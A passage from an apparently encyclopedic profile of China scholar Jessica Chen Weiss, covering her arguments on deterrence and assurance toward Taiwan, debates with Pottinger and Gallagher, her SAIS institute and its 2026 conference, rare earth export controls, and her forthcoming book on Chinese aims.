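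Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by making the consequences look bad. But the opponent also considers what will happen if it holds back. If China's leaders believe Taiwan will become permanently independent whether or not they attack, a threat of punishment may not stop them, because they would lose what they want most even if they held back. An assurance is a credible promise that they will not be punished for restraint. Weiss credits this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. She told The China Project that unconditional assurances are as useless as unconditional punishments, since neither gives the other side a reason to moderate its behavior.

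For its part of the bargain, the United States would tell Beijing that an attack would have severe consequences, and that if China refrains from force, Washington will not use the time to move Taiwan toward independence. Weiss wants US officials to say they care about a peaceful process, not a particular outcome. She also wants them to stop calling Taiwan a strategic asset, because that makes Beijing think Washington is using the island to contain China. She told China Focus that Beijing and Taipei need to offer assurances of their own.

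Weiss supports arms sales and training for Taiwan, and told The Wire China that a trade agreement might do more for the island than visits by American politicians. She mainly objects to symbolic gestures. When a member of Donald Trump's cabinet visited in August 2020, China sent combat aircraft across the center line of the Taiwan Strait, which both sides had treated as an informal boundary. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, China held exercises and missile tests around the island that Weiss called unprecedentedly threatening.

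This sequence does not prove that the visits caused the escalation. Weiss herself said that China used Pelosi's trip as an opportunity to show that it would no longer respect the center line, and a government looking for such an opportunity can usually find another. Her explanation may still be right, because each visit also gave Beijing new reason to fear that American policy was moving toward recognizing Taiwan.

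American presidents also struggle to make assurances believable. Congress is independent, so Pelosi did not need Biden's permission to travel. Former secretary of state Mike Pompeo went to Taiwan in March 2022 and called for diplomatic recognition. Biden said four times that the United States had a responsibility to defend the island, and each time the White House said that policy had not changed. Weiss treats statements like these as a reason to make assurances clearer and more frequent, but they also give Beijing a reason to discount those assurances.

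### Praise and doubt

Johnson's profile of Weiss, *A Professor Who Challenges the Washington Consensus on China*, appeared in The New Yorker on 13 December 2022. He described her as a "loyal and measured opposition" to a rare agreement between the parties, and said that *The China Trap* had placed her among the leading experts who thought the United States was too focused on China as a threat.

The profile used the sociologist David McCourt's division of American China specialists into four groups. "Engagers" had shaped policy from the 1970s to the 2010s. "New cold warriors" had long wanted a harder line. "Strategic competitors" held key posts under Biden, including Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi at the National Security Council. Weiss belonged to the "competitive coexisters", who accept that the two countries compete but want more contact and a way to live together. McCourt first considered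 calling this group "new engagers", but its members begged him not to because the word had become so unpopular in Washington.

The classification also suggests that the consensus was less complete than the profile's title implies. In *Knowing the PRC*, McCourt argues that talk of a new consensus ignores wide disagreement among China specialists. Elected politicians probably agreed with one another more than the specialists did.

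Susan Thornton, a retired senior diplomat, called Weiss "extremely brave" for criticizing Biden when the likely alternatives were worse. Daniel Larison, a critic of hawkish foreign policy, also welcomed her warning in *Challenging the Groupthink on China* (2022). On the right, The American Spectator's *They Always Blame America First* placed her in a tradition of Democrats who blame their own country for its conflicts. That title summarizes Weiss's essay poorly, since the essay's second paragraph lists China's abuses, although she does ask Washington to change more of its behavior than many conservatives think justified.

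Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College raised a more serious objection on a panel with Weiss at Harvard. He said he saw no evidence that China wanted to reciprocate, and cited its refusal to hold meaningful talks on arms control. Weiss did not claim to know that China would reciprocate. She told Johnson that the likely result of the present course was "too catastrophic not to test the proposition that there is an alternative". Her argument is a good reason to make low-risk offers that are easy to withdraw, but it would not justify a concession that China could keep after breaking its side of the deal.

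### The argument with Pottinger and Gallagher

In the spring of 2024, Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher made almost the opposite case from Weiss's. Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security advisor, and Gallagher had chaired the House committee on competition with China. In *No Substitute for Victory*, they argued that Biden was giving up a long-term victory for a short-term thaw, and that the United States should try to win the competition instead of managing it. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes their definition of winning, in which China's rulers would give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people would explore forms of government that did not depend on repression.

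Weiss replied with James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state and the dean of SAIS, which she joined that July. In *The Perils of Estrangement*, Weiss and Steinberg (2024) said that they too hoped for a freer China but that American pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it. Pottinger and Gallagher had said they did not want forcible regime change, but Weiss and Steinberg answered that the plan's tactics would still produce a hostile leadership that could rally the public with nationalism, and would drive away allies who did not want to choose sides. They compared the plan to "rollback", the 1950s idea of pushing back Soviet power, and asked why anyone should expect the leaders of a nuclear-armed state to give up quietly.

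They also cited a 2023 survey in which 87 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted leaders to focus more on avoiding a military conflict than on preparing for one. Two foreign policy advocacy groups commissioned the survey. Its question contrasts avoiding conflict with preparing for it, but many people think the two go together, and someone who believes that military strength prevents war could choose either answer.

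*Foreign Affairs* published their reply alongside others in *What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues. In a response included there, Pottinger and Gallagher agreed that cold wars are dangerous but said that Xi had already started one. They argued that his hostile policies took shape during Barack Obama's presidency, when Washington was trying hard to reassure Beijing. They also blamed détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, for encouraging Soviet aggression.

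Pottinger and Gallagher made their best point by quoting Weiss and Steinberg, who had written that China's economic troubles, together with American efforts to become more competitive, had "created a window" for steadier relations. Pottinger and Gallagher took this as support for the historian Richard Pipes, who argued in 1984 that failure and worry made the Soviet regime less aggressive, while confidence made it more so. Chubb's research, which Weiss had used in *The China Trap*, points in a similar direction.

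Weiss had partly answered this two years earlier. She told The China Project that trouble at home had tended to make China's leaders more moderate abroad, but that outsiders would be wrong to think this made it safe to confront them. China's reaction to Pelosi's visit, at a time of serious economic problems, supports her view. A government that is cautious about starting disputes may still respond forcefully when it thinks someone else has started one. Neither side had good evidence about how years of deliberate outside pressure would affect a country as rich and as closely tied to the world economy as China.

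Events had also weakened one of Weiss's examples. In 2022 she had counted the effort to stop China from giving Russia military aid as a success. But in April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that China was "overwhelmingly the number one supplier" of Russia's war machine, a statement Pottinger and Gallagher quoted. The effort may have had some effect, since supplying parts and equipment for making weapons is different from supplying finished weapons, but much less than intended.

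Weiss and ChinaTalk also disagreed about whether public criticism helps people in China. Weiss had told The Wire China that condemnation by a hostile foreign government can make citizens less concerned about abuses in their own country. In a response to her and Steinberg, ChinaTalk wrote that most experts believed attention to Xinjiang, where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs, had led the party to ease its controls somewhat. Both claims could be true, since criticism might restrain officials while annoying the public.

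Doshi's contribution is especially useful for judging Weiss's case because he came from the rival camp of strategic competitors and had just left Biden's National Security Council. He defended export controls, tariffs and closer alliances but rejected victory as a goal, arguing that Beijing would have little reason for restraint if it thought Washington wanted to end Communist rule. He favored "tactical reassurance", which meant explaining the limits of American aims on particular issues such as Taiwan and technology. He doubted that reassurance could settle the fundamental disagreements, so he expected less from diplomacy than Weiss did. Pottinger and Gallagher thought even this was too hopeful, and quoted a passage from Doshi's book about how often China had gone back on its tactical concessions.

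## Johns Hopkins SAIS, the institute she directs and her recent work

Weiss joined SAIS on 1 July 2024, the same summer that *Foreign Affairs* published her exchange with Pottinger and Gallagher. Her chair is named after David M. Lampton, a China scholar and emeritus professor at the school. SAIS also hired Jeremy Wallace, who has written with her about China and the international order. According to the announcement, which the China and the World Program republished, Weiss would direct a new institute that SAIS planned to open that fall. It would bring together scholars, practitioners, and people from companies and nonprofits.

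### The institute and its first report

Weiss directs ACF, whose stated purpose, as the China and the World Program described it in February 2025, is to "add rigor and reason" to public and policy discussions of China. The institute also promotes research and supports younger scholars and practitioners. Its stated purpose follows from Weiss's conclusion, while in government, that public debate was limiting what officials could do.

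ACF held its first workshop on 7 October 2024. It launched publicly in early 2025 with a day of sessions on American policymaking, the Chinese economy, artificial intelligence and a new report, *Getting China Right at Home*. The report, which grew out of the workshop, collects memos by 17 contributors, with an introduction by Weiss. The Washington International Trade Association republished the introduction as *There Are Dangers to Overestimating China* (2025).

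Weiss starts from the premise, which she thinks both parties accept, that the United States cannot deal well with China unless it gets its policies at home right. She argues that Washington has only begun to consider what Americans lose through its security measures. The introduction lists many dangers from China, including theft of intellectual property, penetration of critical infrastructure and harassment of critics living abroad. But China is also a large export market and a supplier that American businesses depend on, and its students, professors and entrepreneurs have contributed to American science and technology.

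Weiss wrote that the report "makes no attempt to present a consensus", and each memo gives only its authors' views. Some contributors wanted the government to audit the domestic costs and benefits of policies meant to protect American leadership. Others wanted it to distinguish more carefully between national and local bodies, and between public and private ones, because they pose different levels of risk.

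Two of the memos deal with scientists under suspicion. Yasheng Huang, a professor of management at MIT, advised Chinese American researchers to comply with disclosure rules, take part in policy debates, form alliances with other communities and speak openly about discrimination. Gisela Perez Kusakawa wrote about Asian Americans accused of espionage. She is executive director of the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), and Huang is one of its leaders. Weiss had cited the forum's survey in *The China Trap*. The forum campaigns for the rights of Asian American scientists, so its leaders are well placed to describe how investigations have harmed researchers, but less likely to dwell on how much espionage the investigations prevented.

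The report also covers technological competition and data security. Its contributors include Samm Sacks, who has worked on Chinese technology policy for about 15 years, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo. In her introduction, Weiss presents technology as a tradeoff in which the government has to combat spying and theft without driving away the foreign talent that helped put American research ahead.

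### The 2026 conference

ACF has since started a series of papers called ACF Insights, recruited senior and junior fellows, and held private roundtables. On 3 April 2026 it hosted a day-long conference in Washington. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, released the recordings in four parts, beginning with Kuo (2026), *The China Debate We're Not Having*.

In her opening remarks, Weiss said that much of the policy debate treats any Chinese progress as a loss or a threat to the United States, and that people had not examined this assumption closely enough. She wanted to know which of the two countries' interests really conflict, which merely compete and which might be complementary. She also thought politics had shifted. Donald Trump's second administration was putting more weight on economic balance and what it called a "decent peace" in the Asia-Pacific. A senior Biden official had told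 one of ACF's roundtables that the United States may have reached "peak competition" under Biden. Weiss concluded that the old consensus on China might be over and that nothing had yet replaced it.

She may have been too quick to declare the old consensus over. The 21st Century China Center's *Key Takeaways 2026 Washington China Forum* (2026) summarizes a January meeting of more than 100 people that the center ran with the Council on Foreign Relations. Its first finding was that there was still a bipartisan consensus in Congress that China is the central strategic challenge. A president can change the tone of policy quickly, but Congress writes the laws on trade and technology and can hold hearings without the president's support.

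The first panel discussed what China wants. Weiss said that Beijing's minimal aims were sovereignty, security and development, and that it also wanted more legitimacy and leadership in the international order. She did not think it was ready to step in where the United States had pulled back. Chinese experts she had spoken to knew how problems at home had limited American leadership, and did not want China to become overextended in the same way.

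Dan Taylor, a former US intelligence analyst and a senior fellow at ACF, reached a similar view from the public statements of Chinese leaders. In a paper for ACF Insights, he argues that these statements do not support the common claim that China wants to replace the United States as the dominant world power. Arthur Kroeber, who runs an economic research firm, attributed China's huge trade surpluses to weak demand at home, not to a hostile strategy. Shao Yuqun, from a research institute in Shanghai, said that erratic American policy had itself destabilized the international order.

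Kuo, who admires Weiss, described the panel's framing as "relatively sanguine". By his account, none of the four speakers argued that China wants to displace the United States. The conference was about neglected assumptions, and it would have been a better test of its own assumptions if the panel had included someone who held the opposite view, such as Andrew Erickson, who had already debated Weiss at Harvard. Taylor's method is also limited, because leaders with larger ambitions would have good reason not to announce them.

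### Artificial intelligence

In her own brief remarks on AI at the conference, Weiss said that AI, other technology and cybersecurity were where "many of the most vital stakes live" and where the two countries might escalate a conflict without meaning to. She described the American economy and society as reorganizing around the idea of AI dominance, and asked what success would look like, whether it was enough to "beat China", and who should decide. These questions extend her older complaint that Washington competes without saying what it wants, but they do not imply a position on particular policies, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China.

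The other speakers had more definite views but did not all agree. On the technology panel, which Kuo released in May, the moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word. Selina Xu, who works on China and AI for the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was doubtful. She said the United States might not be immune if AI had destabilizing effects in China, and that it was unclear whether China was racing toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, accepted the word whether or not it described the relationship accurately. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, called the competition a "diffusion marathon", in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy.

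In the last session, the political scientist Henry Farrell spoke with Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office. According to Sinica's summary, Nelson objected to treating AI as so exceptional that existing laws and institutions do not apply to it. She also disagreed that the Trump administration's AI policy was deregulation. In her view, export controls, the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and restrictions on skilled immigrants amounted to an industrial policy with little democratic input.

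During questions after the technology panel, an audience member pointed out that the earlier sessions had not discussed race and xenophobia. The omission was surprising because fear of anti-Asian violence had helped draw Weiss into public debate, and ACF's first report had covered the subject at length.

### What would count as success

Weiss published *The Case Against the China Consensus* in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. She argued that the United States was in an open-ended competition with no clear measure of success. This made it easy for opponents to attack the Biden administration's record. The administration's defenders replied that its policies matched a broad consensus about the challenge from China. That reply did not answer the criticism, because people can agree that a problem is serious without agreeing on how to solve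 it.

She also thought that campaign talk and congressional hearings were doing harm by making it harder to distinguish ordinary business, science or teaching that involved Chinese partners from activities that posed a real security risk. Companies, researchers and students had given up legal and useful work because they could not be sure whether it would later look disloyal. This argument goes further than *The China Trap*, which had mostly cited surveys of how scientists felt. Kuo (2024), in *The Case Against the China Consensus, with Jessica Chen Weiss of SAIS*, summarized her alternative as a policy that reduces the risks of ties with China while keeping their benefits.

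Biden's advisers had an answer to the charge that they had no goal. In 2019 Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who later helped lead his China policy, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should not expect the competition to end as the Cold War did. They wanted a steady state in which the two countries coexist on terms favorable to America. If that is the aim, the lack of an end point is deliberate. Weiss's objection still has some force, because officials managing a steady state also need to know whether it is getting better or worse, and whether a given tariff or visa rule helps. The audits some ACF contributors proposed would be one way to find out.

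In August 2025 Weiss argued on *Deep Dish*, a podcast of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, that reflexive rivalry was making the United States weaker (summarized in China and the World Program, 2025). She put resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, ahead of dominance, and said that "strategic integration" with other economies could protect American interests.

Weiss stated the goal most recently in "A Cold Peace Between the US and China Is Good Enough", an essay published in the Financial Times on 15 May 2026. A cold peace is a relationship in which two states avoid war without becoming friends or settling their main disputes. The title is a modest answer to the question she had asked at the April conference about what "new resting state" the two countries could reach beyond the outcome of a summit expected in May. A cold peace is a much less ambitious goal than the engagement of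 the 1990s, which should make it easier to defend in Washington. Pottinger and Gallagher's criticism of détente still applies to it, however. If they are right that Moscow used the calmer 1970s to expand its influence, Beijing might do the same with a cold peace.

### Rare earths

Weiss's latest essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *How China Found Its Most Potent Weapon* (Xiong and Weiss, 2026), is about rare earths, the strongest economic weapon that China has used against the United States. Manufacturers need these 17 metals for powerful magnets, electric motors and many weapons, and China has a near monopoly on the industry. The essay begins with a remark that Deng Xiaoping made in the early 1990s: "The Middle East has oil, China has rare-earth elements." Many people now quote this as an early, veiled threat that China would one day cut off its customers, as Arab oil producers had done in 1973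 to punish countries that supported Israel.

The essay appeared online on 18 August 2026 and offers what its subtitle calls "the real history" of China's dominance. The word "found" in the title suggests that Beijing discovered the value of this weapon over time rather than planning it from the start. That would fit Weiss's general view that Chinese policy is less coherent than it looks from Washington.

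William Chou of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, had earlier given a more hostile account of China's record. In September 2010 China cut off rare earth exports to Japan after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the disputed islands. In August 2023 it announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, in response to American limits on chip sales, and in December 2024 it announced an export ban on both. Between 2022 and 2024, China's worldwide exports fell by 36 percent for gallium and 42 percent for germanium.

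Chou's examples show that Beijing has been willing to use minerals as a weapon since at least 2010, although some researchers doubt that it ordered a full embargo that year. The examples cannot show what Deng intended two decades earlier. Gallium and germanium are not rare earths, so those figures are evidence about China's use of minerals in general. For a government deciding how to respond today, China's recent conduct matters more than its original motives. The history is more useful for judging whether other Chinese industries are part of a long plan to gain power over foreign customers.

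The events of 2025 partly support both readings. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS 2026) found that China sharply reduced exports of critical raw materials that year, at first in response to American tariffs. This looks like the action-reaction spiral that Weiss described in *The China Trap*. But the cuts affected almost every country, so retaliation against Washington does not fully explain them. Beijing let most of these exports rise again later in the year, at lower and strictly controlled levels. Stopping them entirely would have given customers a much stronger reason to find other suppliers.

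### A book on what China wants

Weiss's next book, *What China Wants: And What It Means for the World*, is due from Oxford University Press in 2027. When she joined the Asia Society, it listed her forthcoming Oxford book as *A World Safe for Autocracy*, the title of her 2019 essay. The new title omits "autocracy", which suits an argument that ideology does not drive China's foreign policy.

According to the publisher's description, posted by the China and the World Program, the book rejects the view that Beijing has an unwavering ambition to displace the United States and remake the world order. Weiss explains Chinese policy by the three aims she named at the conference. Sovereignty covers China's territory and its freedom from outside interference, above all its claim to Taiwan. Security includes the safety of the Communist Party's rule, and development means continued economic growth. These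 aims often conflict. For example, a show of force over Taiwan may satisfy nationalists but frighten away the foreign investors and customers that growth depends on. Weiss argues that such conflicts produce unexpected changes of course instead of a coherent grand strategy, and leave Beijing more room for maneuver than most analysts think.

The book also covers Chinese influence in international institutions and the party's flexible use of ideology. Like *Powerful Patriots*, it presents nationalism as a constraint on China's leaders as well as a source of strength. It concludes, much as she had advised earlier, that both governments should offer credible assurances and stop treating competition as an end in itself.

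Rush Doshi made the main opposing case in *The Long Game* (2021). Drawing on a large collection of party documents, he argued that since the end of the Cold War China has followed a strategy to displace American order, first in Asia and then globally. Taylor also relies on what Chinese leaders have said and written but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, so the disagreement is partly about which texts to use and how literally to take them.

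Weiss's approach has a difficulty similar to the one in her work with Wallace. Because the three aims conflict, an analyst can explain almost any Chinese decision afterward by saying that one of them took priority. The theory would be much stronger if analysts could use it to predict which aim will take priority and when. The publisher's summary is also advertising, and reviewers have yet to assess the evidence behind it.

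### Positions in late 2026

Weiss remains the Lampton Professor at SAIS and the faculty director of ACF. According to the author's note to her August 2026 essay with Xiong, she is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis. Nonresident fellows contribute to a think tank but work mainly elsewhere. Her title was "senior fellow" in her September 2024 *Foreign Affairs* note, and "nonresident" had appeared in her biography by February 2025.

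In September 2026 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations listed Weiss as a director, 13 years after she finished its program for younger scholars. The chair is Charlene Barshefsky, who negotiated with Zhu Rongji over China's entry to the World Trade Organization. Other directors include Lampton; Taylor Fravel, who wrote with Weiss about Taiwan; and Susan Thornton, who praised Weiss for criticizing Biden. The board also has former officials such as Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and executives from companies including Walmart, Disney and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.
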